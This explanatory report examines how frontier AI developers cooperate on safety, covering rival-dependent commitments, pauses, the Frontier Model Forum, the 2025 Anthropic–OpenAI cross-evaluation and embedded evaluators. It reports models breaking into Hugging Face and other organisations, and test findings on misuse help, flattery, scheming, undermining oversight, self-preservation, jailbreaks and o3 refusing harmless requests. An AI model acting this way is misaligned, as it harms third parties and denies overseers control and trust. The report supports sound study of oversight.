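Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that buyers, liability law and regulation normally reward a company for making safe products, but that these pressures are weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and regulators may not understand it well enough to write good rules.

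Askell and colleagues used the same kind of table as the worked example. They define cooperation as keeping investment in safety at an acceptable level, which leaves a company free to compete on everything else. They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely.

| Factor | Meaning | Value in the example, *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to cooperate | *p*, the chance that the rival joins |
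| Shared upside | Both do well if both cooperate | −3 |
| Low exposure | A company that cooperates alone loses little | −10 |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by exploiting a cooperative rival | −2 |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if neither cooperates | −6 |

Reducing *s* from 3 to 1 leaves the lone joiner less exposed and gives the outsider less of an advantage. A joint body could also help through inspections, which would give companies grounds for trust, and penalties, which would reduce the advantage of staying out. A serious accident also changes the calculation, because it reminds both companies how bad the outcome could be for both of them.

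A single-round game may be too pessimistic a model of competition between AI companies. Companies deal with each other year after year, so each can reward cooperation and retaliate against cheating, and trust can grow. Trust can also collapse if one company visibly loses confidence in another. Very rapid AI progress would make cooperation harder, since a company that expected one decisive lead would care less about later retaliation. A close race would also make it harder, because a small cut in safety might decide who comes first.

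The size of *s* is uncertain in practice. Being first often brings customers, data and talented staff, but later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that AI might not have a first-mover advantage, and described their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. They noted that drug companies also profit from speed, yet product safety has not generally collapsed, most likely because regulation, liability and buyers had made carelessness expensive.

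Askell and colleagues also acknowledged that they had simplified the problem. Real companies can cooperate to varying degrees, some neglect safety without deciding to, and they may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. For convenience, Askell and colleagues mostly treated companies as caring only about profit, though they did not believe this and warned that treating companies that way could help make it true.

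Their table also treats each company as a single decision-maker, so it cannot show a dispute between safety staff and a chief executive. It leaves out the possibility, which Gomez of Cohere feared, that a company joins a scheme to write rules that hurt smaller competitors. Companies can also have a common interest in ending competition that benefits the public. Askell and colleagues gave the example of a price war, which companies would like to stop even though customers want it to continue.

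### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers have written conditions about their rivals into their policies. The oldest is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, so it would have a large say in whether any rival qualified.

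It is unclear whether this promise still stands. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, the statement he published in April, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter on OpenAI's website still included the promise in June. Altman's statement includes a vaguer expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

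OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

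The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Requiring OpenAI's safeguards to be stronger than the rival's stops the company from matching the worst behaviour in the industry, but ties its minimum to that behaviour. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2025 clause is probably still in force.

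In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards to developers collectively, because the safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant companies used them. It wrote that its own adoption might depend on what others did. In early 2026 its chief executive was still suggesting that no company could slow down alone without some input from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

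Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive told *Time* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

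Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in effect since July 2026, cites a "collective action problem". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

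The policy still contains promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
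- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will delay as needed until it at least matches their overall reduction in risk.

Neither promise covers the case in the worked example, where a rival is close behind and less careful. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026). Because that decision is left to Anthropic, its rivals cannot rely on it to pause.

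The disagreement over this policy is about what happens when one careful company stops. In the worked example, a company that joins alone makes an accident slightly less likely. Anthropic, however, fears that its absence from the frontier would make the industry more dangerous. If that is right, a promise to pause regardless of rivals could do harm. But any developer can believe that it is the responsible one, and this belief lets it keep selling its products. Nobody has measured how much safer the industry is because a particular company stayed at the frontier.

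Conditional promises can also help companies cooperate. Suppose both companies in the worked example promise to join if and only if the other does. Neither can then be the only one to join, so even with *s* = 3 each has to choose between −3 if both join and −6 if neither does, and both should join. An honest conditional promise may also be worth more than an absolute one that a company would abandon under pressure.

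This works only if each company can check what the other is doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply. It thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments, with voluntary review by independent bodies in the meantime. A shared testing body could supply the missing evidence. Until one exists, every developer can point to a rival it is unsure about, and such a rival will usually be easy to find because several American and Chinese companies are competing.

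In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It later proposed requiring all leading developers to prove their safeguards work before passing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not suffer commercially, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

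### Companies that paused alone

In 2026 developers sometimes held back without waiting for their rivals, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in April. OpenAI went further after its models broke into Hugging Face, and published more about what the work cost.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running frontier models that summer in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted the work piece by piece under stricter controls. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards in smaller ones.

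OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varied widely between tasks. It did not give a total cost in dollars. Many tests and training jobs for Astra, its next model, remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

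In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, and later said it had done so despite losing ground to competitors, RBC-Ukraine reported. It also held back a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow down releases. The company had also put off its stock-market listing for the year while it worked on safety, the Los Angeles Times reported.

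These pauses are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop. Altman wrote that pacing would be "well worth this cost" and that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. If a company can bear a moderate delay, *s* may be smaller than executives usually suggest. Amodei made a related argument about countries, writing that slowing progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

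OpenAI paused after its own models had attacked another company. It had strong selfish reasons to stop, because carrying on unchanged would have risked a second breach, which would have done more harm to its reputation and its dealings with regulators. Its closest rival was also dealing with breaches that summer, which may have made a short delay less damaging. A company with no recent accident and a rival about to launch would face a harder choice. The pause also lasted only two weeks, which is short compared with the months it can take to develop a new model.

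OpenAI also kept control of the pauses, since it set the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. A shared testing scheme would take away some of that control, so an executive could be willing to accept the drawbacks of a pause and still refuse to join.

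## Shared testing and information sharing so far

Under the joint arrangements that developers have accepted so far, each company decides what it discloses and when it releases a model. Six developers exchange information through an industry association. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and in 2026 several developers let outside evaluators examine systems that the public cannot use.

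### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it was an industry-supported non-profit with those six members.

In October 2023 the Forum and several philanthropic donors started an AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million for independent research, roughly what CAISI receives in a year.

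The Forum's founders wanted it to become a secure channel for warnings about AI risks. It needed 20 months to get there. Technical experts and lawyers from the member companies spent about a year working out what firms could tell one another, and in March 2025 all the members signed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out:

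- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and ways of corrupting the data it learns from.
- Threats specific to frontier AI.
- Capabilities of concern, such as helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems or operating without human control.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share safety and security information with one another, although the Forum's mandate also mentions governments and civil society. They do so voluntarily and in confidence, under arrangements meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this has helped them make their models safer. Because the exchange is confidential, outsiders cannot judge that claim, or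 tell how much information members have shared or whether any member has withheld something serious.

One use of the channel became public in April 2026, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to Armbruster's *Frontier Model Forum*. The copying technique, distillation, trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. All three companies lose money if a competitor can cheaply reproduce their work, so they had a strong reason to cooperate. A company has much less reason to tell rivals about its own failures. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information. Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

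The Frontier Model Forum also publishes guidance, some of which addresses differences in how developers measure danger. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a March 2025 paper on how to report tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The paper sorts the results into those a company should publish, show only to trusted experts, or keep private. Another paper, from May 2025, describes an emerging consensus on the level of biological capability at which a model may need more testing or stronger safeguards.

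The Frontier Model Forum (2025) published guidance on outside assessors in August 2025. It distinguished between checking whether a developer's own tests support its conclusions and retesting the model by independent methods, and it left developers to decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply they should look. Members can ignore this guidance and remain members. Sharing information is also voluntary, so a company that doesn't tell the others about an incident hasn't broken any commitment to them.

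### The mutual test of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Both used the other's public API, and each company switched off some of its filters so that the tests could run. The results therefore show how the models themselves behaved, which may differ from what ChatGPT or Claude customers would have seen.

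| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, undermining oversight | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming |
| Could testers read the rival model's reasoning? | No | Yes |

Anthropic put most of its effort into long simulated conversations. A version of Claude Opus 4 that does not refuse requests played the user and invented the setting, starting from 250 prompts. Another copy of Claude scored the results. For the misuse scores, Anthropic combined about 1,000 32-turn conversations with 250 longer ones. It also ran the same tests on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for comparison.

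Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reported that the reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When their instructions encouraged it, they helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials or plan attacks on sporting events, usually after no more than a direct request. GPT-4.1 also drew up a portfolio for an imaginary 68-year-old retired widow who had said she was worried about volatility. It put 55 per cent of her money into shares, including funds that borrow to magnify their returns, and calculated that the adviser's fees would rise from about 1 per cent a year to around 3.

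Claude did badly on some of the same tests. Opus 4 also helped with misuse, though it resisted more and needed more elaborate pretexts. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage users who seemed delusional, often after suggesting that they seek help. All the models occasionally reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to, and Opus 4 did so slightly more often than the others. Caution also made o3 refuse harmless requests in about 4 per cent of these deliberately extreme conversations, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

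OpenAI (2025) grouped its tests into four families:

- Conflicting instructions. A business that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions, which users should not be able to override. In one test, users tried to extract a password hidden in those instructions. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score. The Claude models were also the best at resisting users who pressed them to break the standing instructions.
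- Jailbreaks. The Claude models resisted these less well than o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario the gap closed once OpenAI corrected mistakes by its automatic grader.
- Invented facts. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, and were often wrong when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but invented more. The models could not look anything up on the web.
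- Scheming, in which a model deceives people or works against them. Sonnet 4 and o3 did this least. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before acting than when it did not.

Both companies warned against ranking the models by these numbers, because each knew its own models better than the other's and had designed the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. Some of OpenAI's prompts for the test of conflicting instructions were attacks that people had developed against particular OpenAI models. Replaying the same messages to Claude gave Claude an advantage.

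Anthropic used Claude as the judge, which could have biased the scores in the other direction. But the judge could rarely identify the model it was scoring, and o3 scored well, so simple favouritism is unlikely to explain the main results. More seriously, Anthropic could not read the reasoning of OpenAI's models and had to leave out the tests that depend on it.

The exercise showed that rivals could test each other's models, publish unflattering results and still speak well of each other. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's results had taught them about their own models' limitations. OpenAI found Anthropic's stranger scenarios useful but thought the main weaknesses they exposed were already among its priorities. Neither company named a release it had delayed because of the tests, and a delay was hardly possible because every model involved was already on sale. By the time the results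 came out, OpenAI had also launched GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

### Commercial access and later comparisons

In late July, between the testing and the publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI's engineers had been using its coding tools before GPT-5 launched, in breach of terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating rivals' systems was standard industry practice, and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

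Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, later told TechCrunch that the dispute had nothing to do with the joint exercise. The dispute still showed how fragile the exercise was, because safety testers and product engineers can use the same interface, and the company that owns the model decides which use counts as safety testing.

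Researchers have since compared several companies' models without any exchange between the companies. In one project, Anthropic worked with Thinking Machines Lab to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 scenarios that required a choice between conflicting principles. Researchers need only customer accounts to run this kind of study, but they cannot use it to test models that developers have not yet released.

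METR got much more access in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read those models' unedited reasoning. METR wanted to understand the risks from the developers' own use of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves over a long period.

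This was the closest that frontier developers had come to a shared testing body. One outside evaluator examined four competitors in the same month, and the companies did not have to show their unreleased models to one another. This avoids the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where competitors who learn how close the race is may cut safety to stay ahead. However, the testing was a pilot, and the companies took part voluntarily.

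On 14 September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, his own company and three or four leading Chinese developers run their safety tests on one another's models, according to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA* (2026). Speaking remotely to the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, he argued that each company would otherwise continue to judge the safety of its own models, while a competitor would raise the alarm if it saw something worrying.

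La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reported that Musk proposed having large AI companies test models before release. He conceded that the method might be imperfect but thought it would make finding problems far more likely. He said his rivals had not agreed to it.

A competitor makes a good examiner in some ways because it has the expertise, the computing power and an incentive to find faults. But it might exaggerate those faults, or learn enough from an unreleased model to speed up work on its own. Including Chinese companies would make the scheme more useful but much harder to arrange. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, the US government stopped Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and that autumn it objected even to early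 testing by the British government.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

Two days before Musk spoke, Amodei and Altman had promised to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Both companies had already used outside testers. OpenAI had let independent groups examine early versions of its models since GPT-4, usually to answer a specific question about a model's abilities. An embedded evaluator stays longer and can pursue questions that arise during the work.

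The investigation of the Hugging Face breach had shown why the extra time would help. OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, examine its internal records. They initially had two days on site, and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The records were so extensive that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Greenblatt described as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

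### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on preserving readable reasoning before they joined OpenAI. Both had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, where Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real cause was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

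Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, he wrote that the company told him in their last call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied, and he said the reasons given for the dismissals were a pretext. Wang thought the message to remaining employees was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

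OpenAI's research leaders gave a different explanation in a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, unnamed people familiar with the matter had told The Wall Street Journal that the three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

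These accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company has not cleared, and may not know where the limit is. OpenAI did not publicly say what information was involved or which procedure the researchers had broken, so outsiders cannot judge whether the punishment was fair. Thezvi observed that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but they had not seen the evidence either.

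Whatever the cause, the dismissals removed people who had run much of OpenAI's cooperation with outsiders. A commenter quoted by thezvi credited the three with central roles in the July open letter, the METR and Redwood investigation, and a campaign for a common standard on monitoring models' reasoning. The three wrote in an open letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Evaluators depend on conversations with staff to learn which records are worth reading.

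Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull away from METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including an industry-wide commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The assessors OpenAI announced the following month included METR.

### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

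Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in limited areas, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

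According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which is based on a TechCrunch article, METR may also tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Middle-tier groups see less but can publish without permission. Lowest-tier groups, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

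OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in the same week that California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
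- METR carries out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models while they are being trained. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo published the fullest terms. The table compares them with METR's at Anthropic.

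| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, broadly as for Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI chooses whom assessors may speak to |
| Publication | No prior approval; redactions in limited categories | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
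| Explaining redactions | Allowed | Allowed |

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces another restriction from Apollo's announcement. Apollo can publish what its team learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. OpenAI may refuse to confirm the information, in which case Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

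Thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the terms as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, was harsher, objecting that in many cases OpenAI approves individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October.

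*Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a Pravda.ru article that draws on an NPR report, says that assessors at OpenAI may have substantive conversations only with employees on an approved list and cannot read internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, thought free access to staff was important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

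A company has legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders see. Its security staff may worry about leaks, and an employee's passing remark can be wrong, so asking for confirmation before publication protects accuracy as well as reputation. But Anthropic also has secrets and accepted wider terms, which suggests that OpenAI could go further. Four assessors with different specialities may notice things that one general team would miss.

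One weakness of Anthropic's arrangement is its small size. Anthropic compared it to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He still preferred the arrangement to none, and wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models became more capable.

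METR has been the most financially independent of the outside evaluators. METR's *Featured Research* notes that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI's policy before the embedded programme was to offer outside testers funding or subsidised computing power, whether or not their results were favourable. An evaluator that takes no fee can criticise a company without risking income from it, but still needs the company's permission to test its models again.

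### Government testers and the British access dispute

Developers have also relied on government institutes to find weaknesses in their products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CAISI discovered two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's own protections at first made the weaknesses look harmless. CAISI then combined them with another kind of attack, which succeeded in about half of its attempts.

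UK AISI's access to models turned out to depend on the US government. The institute had not been able to test Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic launched it on 1 September 2026, the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

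Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and the British government played down the effect.

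A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy may explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the decision to the American request. But Anthropic had given the institute no explanation, and the British tests of Astra are hard to reconcile with that policy unless American testers had already finished with the model.

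On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described this as a reversal by Washington that Narayan had reportedly lobbied for. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that he confirmed the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that ministers had never acknowledged a general loss of access.

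The interruption lasted a few weeks at most, but neither the developers nor the institute had the power to make the final decision about it. A company that relied on British tests to reassure customers or rivals could have lost them for reasons unrelated to their quality. Narayan said he was very confident that the tests would continue, but that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

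## What executives say and do when a joint body is proposed

In the summer of 2026, executives faced proposals that would limit their freedom to decide when to release a model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote one of the proposals. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised some steps at once and left others to rivals or governments. Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies should handle safety themselves.

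### Hassabis as sponsor

Hassabis published his plan for a standards body in July 2026 and briefed White House officials on it that summer, according to Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*, a Romanian account of Politico's reporting. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Hassabis posted that the details needed work but "the direction is correct", and linked to his own plan. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces the post.

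As the sponsor, Hassabis wrote the first draft of the proposal. It would bind Google along with its rivals, but Google can afford tests and fees more easily than a smaller developer can. His sponsorship therefore does not prove that he expected the body to cost Google much. Google would still find it awkward to refuse to join a body like the one he described.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked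 computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he did not explain how he got from one breach to that forecast. The objection is fair, but his case for more testing does not depend on the exact date.

In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense. Models could not yet act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. By 2026 they could study those behaviours directly, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want training to stop.

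He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of them.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government help, including an antitrust waiver.
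3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He ranked these from a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, through testing before release and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to a full slowdown or pause.

Only the first step was unconditional. But it would make the others easier, because evaluators who can see how a company trains its models could also check whether it keeps later agreements. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together" on common standards without waiting for legislation.

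In late November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and the government could block its training, internal use, or commercial release. Amodei still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

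### What Altman and Musk agreed to

Altman replied to the first essay the day it appeared, agreeing with pacing and promising evaluators with employee-like access. The next day he wrote that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements but did not need to wait for them or for an antitrust exemption before starting. He hoped other companies would learn from OpenAI's methods and propose their own, and thought shared standards would produce better results, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

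Altman thus removed one of the usual excuses for delay, but he did not offer to let anyone else limit OpenAI's pace. Musk's first response was just "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan.

Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Unreleased models can also be involved in attacks, as in the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test.

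### Zuckerberg's and Huang's opposition

Zuckerberg responded on X on 15 September, writing that every laboratory had the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace it needed to train its models safely, and could take its own steps to do so. He added that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas and that "other labs can just do this too" (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, Reuters). He therefore accepted outside testing but saw no need for companies to agree on it.

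Accounts differ on what Zuckerberg told President Trump in private. According to Politico's reporting, as relayed by Antena 3, the two spoke by phone on 17 August, after White House officials had shown a plan for an industry regulator to Trump and, separately, to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg told Trump that he opposed the plan. Another person familiar with the matter said that Trump had placed the call and that Zuckerberg had not asked Trump to change his position. According to this person, Zuckerberg asked only that the regulator's appointees share Trump's approach to AI, which many people regard as light-touch. Meta declined to comment.

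Both sources were anonymous, and each may have had reasons to slant their account of the call. The accounts are compatible if Zuckerberg disliked the plan and wanted a lenient regulator in case it went ahead. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reported in early September, after the call, that the plan had not been dropped.

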